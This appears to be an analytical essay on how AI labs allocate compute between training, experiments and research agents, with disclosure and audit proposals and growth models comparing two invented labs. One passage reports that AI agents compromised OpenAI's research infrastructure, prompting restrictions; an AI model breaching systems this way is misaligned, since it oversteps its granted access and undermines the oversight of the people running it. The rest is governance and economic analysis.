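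In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Internal coding inference means running models inside the company to write and test code. This category is close to research-agent compute (K), but K also includes agents that do other research.

OpenAI didn't disclose the starting share, and very different situations fit the same growth figure.

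| Share six months earlier | Share in July 2026 | Left for all other research in July |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 50% |

Agents use very little of the company's research compute in the first row and half of it in the last. Since no share can exceed 100%, the growth figure implies only that the starting share was at most 1%. The figure also covers only research compute. If research took half of OpenAI's chips, a 10% share of research compute would be 5% of the company's total.

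OpenAI's figures on reinforcement learning, by contrast, contain just enough information to work out a share. After the restrictions on Astra in August, compute for other models rose by 17.2%, OpenAI reports, which offset about 85% of the 59.2% fall in compute for Astra-class models. If a is the compute Astra-class models had before the restrictions and o is what the other models had, then

0.172 × o = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

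which makes a about 0.34 times o. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the compute in these workloads before the restrictions, and about a tenth a week later.

Growing 100-fold in six months means doubling about every four weeks. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found a similar rate in October 2026 for researchers' agent use, valued at OpenAI's list prices. He fitted the data with breakpoints, where the growth rate can change, so the monthly doubling describes only the recent part of the data.

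The chart of median spending in OpenAI's September report, which Willison (2026) reproduced, covers only February to August, a weak basis for a forecast. Part of the growth probably came from researchers who went from rarely using agents to using them all day, a change they can make only once.

The two growth rates also measure different things. OpenAI's July figure is a share of research compute, and total research compute grew too. If that total grew as fast as the company's spending, it rose about 1.7-fold over the six months, so the amount used for coding inference rose about 170-fold.

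Agents' share of OpenAI's research compute cannot double every month for long. At that rate, a share of 10% in July would have reached 100% by October, so either agents had much less than 10% in July or the growth in their share has slowed.

### What agent spending measures

The spending figures in OpenAI's September report give a minimum for average use, though not the average itself. In mid-August, four in ten researchers were between the median of $600 a day and the top tenth's $7,000, so they used at least $600 each. Counting nothing for the lower half gives

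0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940 a day

The top tenth account for $700 of this minimum. The true average could be far higher, because a few very heavy users would raise it without changing the median.

For a hypothetical research organisation of 1,000 people, $940 a day each comes to $343 million a year. That is less than 1% of a compute bill like Anthropic's, which is close to $40 billion a year. Three more monthly doublings would raise the minimum to $2.7 billion a year, or about 7% of the same bill. Agents may therefore have gone from a minor use of a lab's chips in August to a substantial one by the end of the year.

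But the November figures suggest slower growth among the heaviest users. Even if everyone in the top tenth had reached $23,000 a day, the maximum Udinmwen reports, their use would have grown only about 3.3-fold in three months, compared with eightfold if it had doubled every month. If only a smaller group reached that amount, the top tenth's use grew even more slowly. The median researcher's use may have grown faster as people who had used agents less caught up.

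None of these dollar amounts shows what the agents cost OpenAI. The price of a token includes a profit margin and the cost of chips kept in reserve for busy periods. Suppose computing costs a lab 30 cents for each dollar of list price, and a chip costs $3 an hour. Then $600 of use takes 60 chip-hours, or two and a half chips running all day. If computing costs 60 cents per dollar, the same $600 takes five chips. These costs are hypothetical, but a lab's profit margin can change the estimated number of chips by a factor of two.

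Prices can also change when chip use does not. If a lab halves its models' prices, the measured value of its agents' work halves even if they generate the same number of tokens on the same hardware. A daily total may also combine expensive tokens from a large model with cheap ones from a small model.

List prices are a better guide to what the lab gives up when chips are scarce and customers would buy every available token, because each dollar of internal use at those prices then costs the lab about a dollar of sales. If the lab has idle chips, internal use costs it little more than the electricity.

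The figures cover only inference, so they leave out the compute that agents need for the experiments they launch.

OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A lab that counted only scientists might report a very different median for the same pattern of work. OpenAI's data cover most, but not all, of its researchers' agent use.

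Running time is a measure that doesn't depend on prices. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time than its research staff worked, and by mid-August they ran for about three times as long. OpenAI's November report added the relative cost, which a lab needs to know when deciding whether to hire people or run more agents. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 for each of 250 working days, $600 of agent use a day adds 15% to the cost of that person's work. At $7,000 a day, the agents cost more than the person. The researcher's cost is again an assumption, and the agent costs are based on list prices.

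The rise of agents hadn't obviously displaced experiments. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter were higher in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's compute had also grown significantly, and this count treats a ten-minute test the same as a month-long run.

### Anthropic's allocation figures

A full breakdown of a lab's compute would be more useful than growth rates or spending per researcher because the shares have to add up to 100%. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic proposed that labs publish such breakdowns and released a snapshot of its own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents.

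The proposal came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Compute is easier to verify than the quality of a researcher's ideas because chips are physical objects and a lab's systems can record what each one is doing.

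It would take several snapshots with the same categories, not just one, to show whether agents are gaining chips at the expense of experiments. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if labs coordinate a slowdown. Outsiders would also need a way to check the numbers, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators inside the company enough access to monitor such metrics.

Evaluators with access may still be unable to publish what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

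### Why workloads are hard to classify

Figures from two labs are comparable only if both sort their workloads the same way. Reinforcement learning is a large source of disagreement because generating the model's practice attempts, called rollouts, is a form of inference. Suppose a run for a new model uses 700 chip-hours on rollouts and 300 on adjusting its parameters. A lab that sorts by what the chips are doing would report 700 chip-hours of internal inference and 300 of training, while a lab that sorts by purpose would report all 1,000 as training.

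The definition of T requires the second method for a released model. If the same run only tests an idea, all 1,000 hours belong to E. The rollouts don't belong to K in either case, although a lab that reported a single figure for "internal inference" might well combine them with its research agents' inference.

Sorting compute by purpose also has problems, as OpenAI's experience that summer shows. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with heavy restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs that looked like ordinary training but whose main purpose was to test new safety and security measures.

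Evaluations have the same ambiguity. A lab may test a model on a set of programming problems as part of an experiment comparing two training methods, or to check for dangerous abilities before release. The computation is the same in both cases, and one set of results may serve both purposes.

Synthetic data links one model's inference to another's training. If a lab runs an existing model for a million chip-hours to write training text, those hours don't count towards the next model's T or as customer use. If the lab already knows the method works, they may not count as an experiment either. Customer use can also contribute to training when a lab trains on the conversations, so some chips serve customers and research at once.

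Agents that launch experiments pose a different problem. Suppose an agent uses 10 chip-hours of inference to write and start an experiment that takes 490. Dividing the compute by type of work puts 2% in K and 98% in E, while dividing it by who started the work assigns all 500 chip-hours to the agent. Both figures for the agent are useful, since the 2% measures the compute used to run it and the 100% shows how much of the lab's research depends on its choices. A lab that reported only the first figure might appear to use agents very little.

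Even with perfect labels, adding up different types of chips requires deciding how much each type counts. Suppose half of a lab's chips are an old type that runs experiments and the other half are a new type that runs agents. Agents have 50% of the chips, but if a new chip performs twice as many operations per second as an old one, they have 67% of the compute. If it also runs language models four times as fast, they have 80% of the inference capacity. Li found that capacity to run agents has grown much faster than peak operations, which suggests that the choice of measure will matter more as labs buy newer hardware.

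### Audited disclosures

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that labs should regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. He wants these reports mainly so that labs can prove they are slowing down. In his view, almost any limit on AI research needs them, even one that doesn't mention compute. For example, a lab that had agreed to delay the internal use of new models could break the agreement by running them on unmonitored chips.

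A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that each lab keep a database of all its workloads, with the chip-hours, chip type and time of each. For research jobs, it would also record the owner's name, the code and the datasets. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and usually a transcript. The lab would keep no transcript for customers whose agreements forbid it to keep their data.

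The log would also link related jobs. An entry for a research job would list the agent that started it and any jobs or agents it started in turn. An entry for internal inference would list the research jobs it launched. An auditor could then calculate both the 2% and the 100% in the agent example without deciding in advance which one matters.

The lab would next convert all its chip-hours into a common unit, estimate how much capacity was idle, and sort the rest with the help of AI classifiers and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen divide work mainly by whether it improves AI capabilities. A workload with any positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This category includes experiments, data generation, training more capable models, and supporting inference.

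Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, defend a similarly strict rule. They consider it much worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include some that doesn't, and they pay little attention to activities that use few chips. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything a lab does as capabilities work, because it would give a lab that had to cut back no reason to move chips to safety research or to customers, whose access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If their exceptions proved hard to judge, they would consider dropping the ones for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

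Dean and Larsen illustrate their reports with two invented compute allocations, one for a lab that is slowing down and one for a lab that is not.

| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, output not used in training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
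| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, which brings the two totals to 66% and 20%. These are examples of what a report could contain, not estimates for any lab. Dean and Larsen also suggest a cap of 15%. They roughly estimate that it would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year if it began in January 2027.

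The categories are too broad for comparing North with South, because final training, experiments and research agents would all count as capabilities research. Two labs could publish identical reports even if one ran ten times as many agents. The underlying log would record internal inference separately, and a lab could publish that figure too with little extra work. But Dean and Larsen also class rollouts and evaluations as internal inference, so the lab would still have to separate agents from those.

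A lab under pressure to report a low number could cheat by running capabilities work on outside computers that the log doesn't cover, or by describing that work as safety research or product development. Executives could also lie, or staff could mislead their own leadership. Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and mislabeled work, partly because neither requires an explicit lie. For example, a team can choose projects that technically qualify as safety work but also make models more capable.

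They would therefore require a lab to state outright that it isn't doing either of these things. If the report were part of a document with legal force, a false statement would carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires, and later moving to financial disclosures or regulation with stronger penalties. They expect this to encourage internal checks too, since a chief executive who faces penalties for errors has reason to make sure the numbers are right.

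Each report, perhaps every two weeks, would also describe around 30 projects from outside capabilities research. The lab would choose them at random, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a fraction f of the compute in this category were really capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project appeared among 30 would be

1 − (1 − f)³⁰

If f is 10%, the chance that a mislabeled project appears in the sample is about 96%. If f is 2%, the chance is about 45% for one report, but one is nearly certain to appear over a year. A reader may still not recognize it, because they have only the lab's description of the project. An auditor with access to the code and datasets in the log would be more likely to notice that a supposed safety project was something else.

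Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even when companies have strong incentives to cheat. They published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in its details. If the 6% refers to a lab's total compute, a lab that reported using 15% for capabilities work, the suggested cap, could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap. At Anthropic's level of spending, that error would amount to about $2.4 billion a year.

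## How the division of compute changes the pace of progress

Effective compute measures the level a lab has reached by a given date. How the lab divides its chips affects how fast algorithmic efficiency (A) rises from there, but even a perfectly audited report of that division wouldn't show how much it matters for the lab's next model. Growth rates in this section are logarithmic, so a quantity that triples in a year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

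A lab that moves chips from final training to research lowers T immediately, so any model it trains today will be worse. But A rises faster, and the benefit accumulates. A forecaster needs an equation for the growth of A to work out when the gain in A outweighs the loss in T.

### The Jones equation

Forecasters usually borrow this equation from the economist Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, and he proposed a modified model. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes its central equation as

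growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

For Jones, A is an economy's stock of ideas and R is its number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues apply the equation to AI, where A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. *GATE* uses the same equation for software, with φ in place of β and spending in place of R.

As before, λ determines how much extra research effort helps at a given moment, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. If β is 0, constant research effort makes A grow at a constant rate. If β and λ are both 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless the lab also doubles its research effort.

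When β is positive, the growth rate of A stays constant only if rising effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty:

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

Dividing the growth of A by the growth of R then gives λ / β, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research.

Moore's law shows how large the effect can be. Chip density grew by about 35% a year for decades, but Jones reports that by the end of that period, sustaining this growth took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. He puts β at about 0.2 for chip density and, assuming that λ is 1, at about 3 for the whole US economy. The return to research was therefore about 5 for chips and about a third for the economy.

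Nobody has a reliable estimate of the return to research in AI. Cunningham and colleagues take the 2024 estimate that A triples each year, assume that research effort also tripled, and get a return of 1. Whitfill and colleagues use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. But if A grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed in 2026, and effort triples, the return is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Estimates of the return therefore vary widely because estimates of the growth of A do.

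The return, λ / β, determines how much a lab gains from a better allocation. Suppose a lab's research effort is already growing steadily, and a new way of dividing its chips doubles that effort at every date from then on. If β is positive, A grows faster at first, but further improvements get harder as A rises, and growth falls back to its old rate. A ends up 2^(λ / β) times as high as it would have been, or twice as high with a return of 1, and that ratio then stays fixed.

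### Combining people, experiments and agents

Counting researchers is no longer enough to measure research effort (R), because labs also use experimental compute (E) and research-agent compute (K). Cunningham and colleagues combine these with human researchers (L) into one index. They assume that all three inputs interact with existing methods in the same way, which lets them use the history of human research as a guide to AI research. This assumption is hard to avoid or test because there is plenty of data on human research but almost none on research by agents.

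The simplest index multiplies the three inputs:

R = L^a × E^b × K^c, with a + b + c = 1

The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more agent compute raises R by c%. Because they add up to 1, doubling every input doubles R. Cunningham and colleagues don't commit to this formula because they think it is unclear how people, AI and experiments combine. Their results depend only on the elasticities at a given moment. The formula keeps the elasticities constant. This would be wrong if agents ran short of chips to test their ideas, the problem that Whitfill and Wu study in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It would also be wrong if only people could do certain essential tasks because, as Whitfill points out, those tasks would always limit progress.

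Agent compute alone doesn't show how much useful work the agents do, because a better model does more with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define

effective AI labour = K × C^γ

where K is the quantity of agents, C is the capability of the model they run on and γ (gamma) is the exponent that converts quality into quantity. To use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) here, they define C as e^ECI. Each extra point on the index then multiplies C by the same factor wherever it falls on the scale, and is worth having e^γ times as many agents.

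To estimate γ, they combined two results. One is Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rate for Epoch AI, under which a tenfold saving in training compute takes 10 to 100 times more inference compute. The other is the relationship between training compute and the ECI, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. Fifteen points are therefore worth one to two orders of magnitude more agents, so

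γ = (1 to 2) / 6.5 ≈ 0.15 to 0.3

Raising a model's ECI by one point is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more agents. If one lab's model is ten points better than a rival's, each of its agents does as much work as 4.5 to 20 of the rival's. Ord's rule of thumb would put γ near 0.22.

These figures are rough. Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson studied techniques such as generating many candidate programs and searching through moves in the board game Hex. The exchange rate also varied by task. When solutions were easy to check, developers could save three to four orders of magnitude of training compute by using five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute. A formula with a constant γ also implies that enough copies of a weak model can always match a strong one, which isn't true when the weak model can't solve the problem at all.

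The study also measured the benefit of using more compute on a single task. A lab with a million agents has to divide its research into a million pieces and then combine the results. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that this could limit progress even after AI has automated research. Ten good agents are easier to coordinate than a thousand poor ones, so if he is right, γ understates the value of a better model.

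A more capable model raises research effort by increasing effective AI labour. A 1% increase in C raises effective AI labour by about γ%, and a 1% increase in effective AI labour raises the index by about c%. If c is 0.15, one extra ECI point raises R by about 2% to 5%. In a research note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in their model and describe their calibration as a loose first draft.

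### Estimating elasticities from spending

Measuring a, b and c directly would require experiments on how labs do research. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a standard result from economics. If a lab does its research as cheaply as possible, the elasticity of each input equals that input's share of research spending.

To see why, let X be the quantity of an input and p its price. An extra dollar buys 1 / p units, so it raises R by the effect of one unit divided by p. If a dollar did more good when spent on agents than on experiments, the lab could move a dollar from experiments to agents and get more research for the same money. Once the lab has made every such improvement, the last dollar has the same effect everywhere. Call that effect m:

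(effect of one more unit on R) / p = m

The elasticity of R with respect to the input is the effect of one more unit, multiplied by X / R. Replacing the effect with m × p gives

elasticity = m × p × X / R

Here p × X is the lab's spending on the input, while m and R are the same for every input. The elasticities are therefore proportional to spending. They add up to 1, so each equals the input's share of total spending. Requiring them to add up to 1 doesn't assume anything about real research, because R is only an index. If doubling every input less than doubles the rate of discovery, a lower λ accounts for that.

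Suppose a lab spends $400 million on researchers, $450 million on experiments and $150 million on agents. Increasing experiments by 1% costs $4.5 million, and increasing agents by 1% costs $1.5 million. If the last dollar is equally useful in both, the increase in experiments raises R three times as much as the increase in agents. The elasticities are 0.40 for researchers, 0.45 for experiments and 0.15 for agents.

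R then grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that R tripled each year because staff and experimental compute had each grown at about that rate and agents had probably been a small expense. The weights are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing a model, while Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI in which people have an elasticity of 0.67.

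A lab could also calculate the growth of R by subtracting the growth of prices from the growth of its total research spending. Outsiders would struggle to do this, because chips get cheaper while salaries don't, and no published price index covers this mix.

The spending method implies that the recent boom in agents has raised R only modestly. If a lab keeps its spending on people and experiments constant and adds agents until they account for 10% of the total, its spending rises by 11%. At constant prices, and leaving aside any improvement in the models, R also rises by 11%, whether the number of agents grew 100-fold or 1,000-fold. With a fixed elasticity of 0.15, however, a 100-fold increase in agents would double R. The results differ because a fixed elasticity makes the first few agents so valuable that the lab would have been foolish not to run more of them earlier.

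Labs may well have been running too few agents. If elasticities are constant, a lab that minimises costs should always spend the same share on agents. At OpenAI, however, the share of research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. Either agents became much more valuable as models improved, or the company's use of them was far from optimal at the start or end of the period. Spending data can't distinguish between these explanations. Cunningham and colleagues accept that if a lab doesn't minimise costs, its spending shares reveal only what it believes each input is worth.

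A shortage of chips would also make spending shares differ from elasticities. If a lab can't buy as many chips as it wants at the market price, another chip is worth more to it than the price, so compute's share of spending is lower than its elasticity. The comparison between experiments and agents would still hold if the lab can freely move chips between them.

An agent can waste compute even when its compute budget is well chosen. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested how well agents use the chips they control, by replaying recorded training runs instead of running new ones. In one task, an agent had to choose among nine optimisers for training a language model. It was clear within half an hour of training that eight of them couldn't meet the required standard, so there was no reason to continue those runs. Across the benchmark, eight models from leading labs used only 52% of their chip time on work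 that the answer required.

The agents' tokens cost almost nothing compared with the chips running their experiments. With an elasticity of 0.45 for experiments, eliminating waste on that scale throughout a lab would raise R by about a third, because (1 / 0.52)^0.45 is 1.34. That estimate is probably too high for a real lab, where people still choose many of the experiments and nobody knows in advance which runs are necessary. Even so, better judgement about when to stop a run could matter as much as a large increase in the number of agents.

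### When only experiments drive efficiency

Whitfill and colleagues (2025) left people and agents out of their model and made experimental compute the only input to algorithmic progress:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

They thought that compute could plausibly be the main constraint on research, and the assumption also made the mathematics simpler. After a period of adjustment that they put at months, A grows λ / β times as fast as E. Their other equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, with an elasticity of about 0.45. Together, these give

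growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of T + λ / β × growth of E)

If labs keep dividing compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate as total compute. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon. With λ / β at 0.95, almost half of this slowdown comes from having fewer experiments to improve A, and the rest comes from smaller training runs. A forecaster who projected A and T separately, and assumed A would stay on its old path, would miss the part caused by fewer experiments.

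Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model forecasts that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The forecast also depends on the shape of the scaling line. When the researchers allowed extra compute to help less at larger scales, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

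Including human researchers in the calculation changes the result only a little. Using the elasticity of 0.67 for people, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, even if hiring continued at the same pace.

Agents are harder to account for. A lab can run many times more of them without adding chips, by moving chips from other uses. In a model where only experiments matter, this can only slow progress, so North's agents would be a pure waste. As Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption that only experiments matter also rules out any acceleration driven by AI researchers, so their forecast can't be evidence against such an acceleration.

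Their model also conflicts with how labs divide compute. In the long run, effective compute is highest when a lab uses λ / β units on experiments for every unit on training. If this ratio, the return to research, is 0.95, the best split is close to even. In 2024, OpenAI used about nine units on experiments for every unit on training, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, reached a similar conclusion about the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The return to research may be much higher than 0.95. Another possible explanation is that "experiments" include generating data and checking that a large run will work, which the model ignores.

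Recent progress also complicates the derivation, which starts from the observation that time horizons had grown at a constant rate. Epoch AI has since found strong evidence that growth in both time horizons and the ECI sped up after 2023. Reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Unless compute also began to grow faster, something besides the amount of experimental compute must have contributed. The slowdown hasn't arrived. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI was still growing rapidly in November 2026.

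### An illustrative race between two labs

The numbers in this example of North and South are invented for illustration. The two labs start with the same A and employ the same number of equally good researchers. Each has 100 units of compute, not counting the chips that serve customers. The elasticities are 0.40 for people, 0.45 for experiments and 0.15 for agents. North runs 11 times as many agents as South and frees up the compute for them by doing a smaller training run.

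| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Final training (T) | 30 | 20 |
| Experiments (E) | 69 | 69 |
| Research agents (K) | 1 | 11 |
| Research effort (R), relative to South | 1 | 1.43 |
| Growth of A in a year | 3 times | 4.8 times |
| Effective compute at the start | 30 | 20 |
| Effective compute after a year | 90 | 97 |

At the start, North has a third less effective compute. The labs have equal staff and experiments, so their research effort differs only because of the agents, by a factor of 11^0.15, or 1.43. If South's efficiency triples in a year, its growth rate is ln 3, or 1.10. North's is 1.43 times as high, or 1.57, so its efficiency grows by a factor of e^1.57, or about 4.8.

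North trains with two thirds as much compute as South, so it needs 1.5 times South's efficiency to match it. The gap between the growth rates is 0.48 a year, so North overtakes South after ln 1.5 / 0.48 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. A forecaster who knew only A times T would have seen South 50% ahead at the start and would have had no reason to expect North to overtake it.

The calculation assumes that the growth of A is proportional to R (λ = 1 in the Jones equation), that ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), and that R stays constant over the year. It also assumes that a lab can turn better methods into a model immediately. Training runs take months, so the public would see North's lead later.

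Keeping R constant leaves out improvements in the agents. Tripling A improves a model as much as tripling T, which is worth 3 to 9 times as many agents by Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rate. If South ran its agents on a model improved by that much by the end of the year, its research effort would be 18% to 39% higher than at the start. North's effort would rise more because its efficiency grows faster, so the crossover would come earlier.

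Allowing ideas to get harder can remove the crossover entirely. If β is 1, each lab's A rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant proportion. After a year, A is 2.1 at South and 2.6 at North, so North is 1.23 times as efficient. That ratio keeps rising but never exceeds 1.43, because permanently having 1.43 times the research effort eventually raises A by a factor of

1.43^(λ / β)

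and no more. North needs 1.5, so it never catches up. If β is 0.2, as for Moore's law, the limit is about 6, and North overtakes after 13 months.

North eventually wins if the return to research is above about 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 1 and Whitfill and colleagues' 0.95 are both slightly below that, while Ho's guess implies a figure of 2.1, well above it. Current estimates therefore don't show which of these labs has the better long-run strategy, even if we take the elasticities as given.

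The example also favours North by giving South a poor allocation. With elasticities of 0.45 and 0.15, a lab should use three units of compute on experiments for every unit on agents, but South uses 69. South could raise its research effort by 36%, without reducing its training run, by using 52.5 units on experiments and 17.5 on agents. North would then need about five years to overtake it. Most of North's advantage comes from South using too little compute on agents, which South could correct in a few days.

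An analyst who estimated elasticities from South's spending would make the opposite mistake. South devotes one seventieth of its research compute to agents. If compute makes up 60% of its research spending, agents make up about 0.9% of the total. The analyst would therefore use an elasticity of 0.009, which implies that 11 times as many agents would raise R by only 2%, and would predict that North needs almost 18 years to catch up.

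| Change to the example | North overtakes South after |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 months |
| Ideas get harder as slowly as for Moore's law (β = 0.2) | 13 months |
| Ideas get harder faster (β = 1) | Never |
| Half the elasticity for agents (0.075) | 22 months |
| South divides its research compute in the best way | 5 years |
| Analyst estimates the agents' elasticity from South's spending | 18 years |

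### What to report beside effective compute

A lab should report A and T separately, along with its total compute, because their product alone is a poor guide to the lab's prospects. After ten months, North could move its agents' chips to final training and train with 31 units instead of 20, while keeping the better methods its agents had found. South couldn't gain those methods by moving chips. So if two labs have the same product of A and T, the one with higher efficiency has more room to improve its next model quickly.

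The report would also need the inputs to research effort: the number of researchers, the compute for experiments and agents, and the capability of the model the agents run on, which may be better than any the lab has released. It should give compute in amounts as well as shares, because a lab that doubles its chips and keeps the same shares doubles both E and K, which in the example raises R by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.52.

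Only the recent growth of A, measured at a fixed amount of training compute, can show whether a lab is using its inputs well. In the original example, efficiency would have risen 1.7-fold at South and 2.2-fold at North after six months. If both labs measured efficiency in the same way, that difference would be visible before North took the lead. The inputs would give an even earlier warning.

Elasticities are the hardest part to supply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly give some teams more staff or more experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose a cheaper version with AI agents in place of people.

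The easiest method they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the elasticities in the example were right and λ were 1, accurate answers would be 32%, 52% and 100%. An answer well below 100% for doubling both would mean that λ is below 1. Managers' guesses could be wrong, but they don't depend on how the lab divides its budget now, so they could reveal a mistake like South's.

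## Whether research agents can replace experiments

Under the research-effort index in the example of North and South, a lab can always raise its research effort by adding agents, even if it never adds a chip for experiments. Real agents may reach a limit, because although they can read old results, work out what a new method ought to do and discard bad ideas, eventually someone has to train a model with the method to see whether it helps. Extra agents are therefore useful only to the extent that reasoning can replace experiments.

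### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe such trade-offs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Let W be the thinking that people and agents do and E the experimental compute, both relative to today's level. With equal weights, research effort is

R = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × W^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The parameter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can swap one input for the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by about σ%. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes R = √(E × W), a product like the one in the index for North and South.

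Suppose a lab gets 100 times more agent labour, so that W is 100, and runs the same experiments as before. If σ is 1, research effort rises by a factor of √100, or 10. If σ is about 0.7, ρ is −0.4 and W^ρ is only 0.16, so

R = (0.5 + 0.08)^(−2.5) ≈ 3.9

More agents shrink the second term further, but the 0.5 from experiments remains. Research effort therefore cannot exceed 0.5^(−2.5) ≈ 5.7 times its starting level.

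| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Only complements produce a ceiling.

The weights also matter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of a leading lab's research spending. If experiments have a weight of two thirds, 100 times the labour raises research effort only 4.6-fold, even when σ is 1. When σ is about 0.7, this weight lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8.

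A lower σ would also slow North. Suppose σ is about 0.7 between agents and everything else, and agents start with the same elasticity of 0.15. North's 11-fold advantage in agents then raises its research effort by a factor of 1.27 instead of 1.43, and North overtakes South after 16 months instead of ten. North's research effort could never exceed 1.5 times South's, however many agents it added.

### Estimates from wages and compute prices

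Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Their method uses the way labs respond to prices. If labs minimise their costs, the CES function implies

log(research compute per employee) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. They cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

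Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements gave total staff costs for some years, and Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps using job adverts and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each lab had probably been using. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they multiplied each lab's estimated training compute by one third, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

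The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and 100 times more labour would raise research effort about 35-fold.

The second version of their model replaces raw compute with the number of frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the training compute of the lab's released models, because useful experiments may have to grow as those models do. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

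A simplified example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and labs respond by using 100 times more of it per employee. Compute per employee has risen by two orders of magnitude while its relative price has fallen by one, so σ is 2. But suppose training runs also grew 100-fold. A frontier experiment now uses 100 times more compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times more relative to wages. Labs still run the same number of frontier experiments per employee despite the higher cost, so σ is 0.

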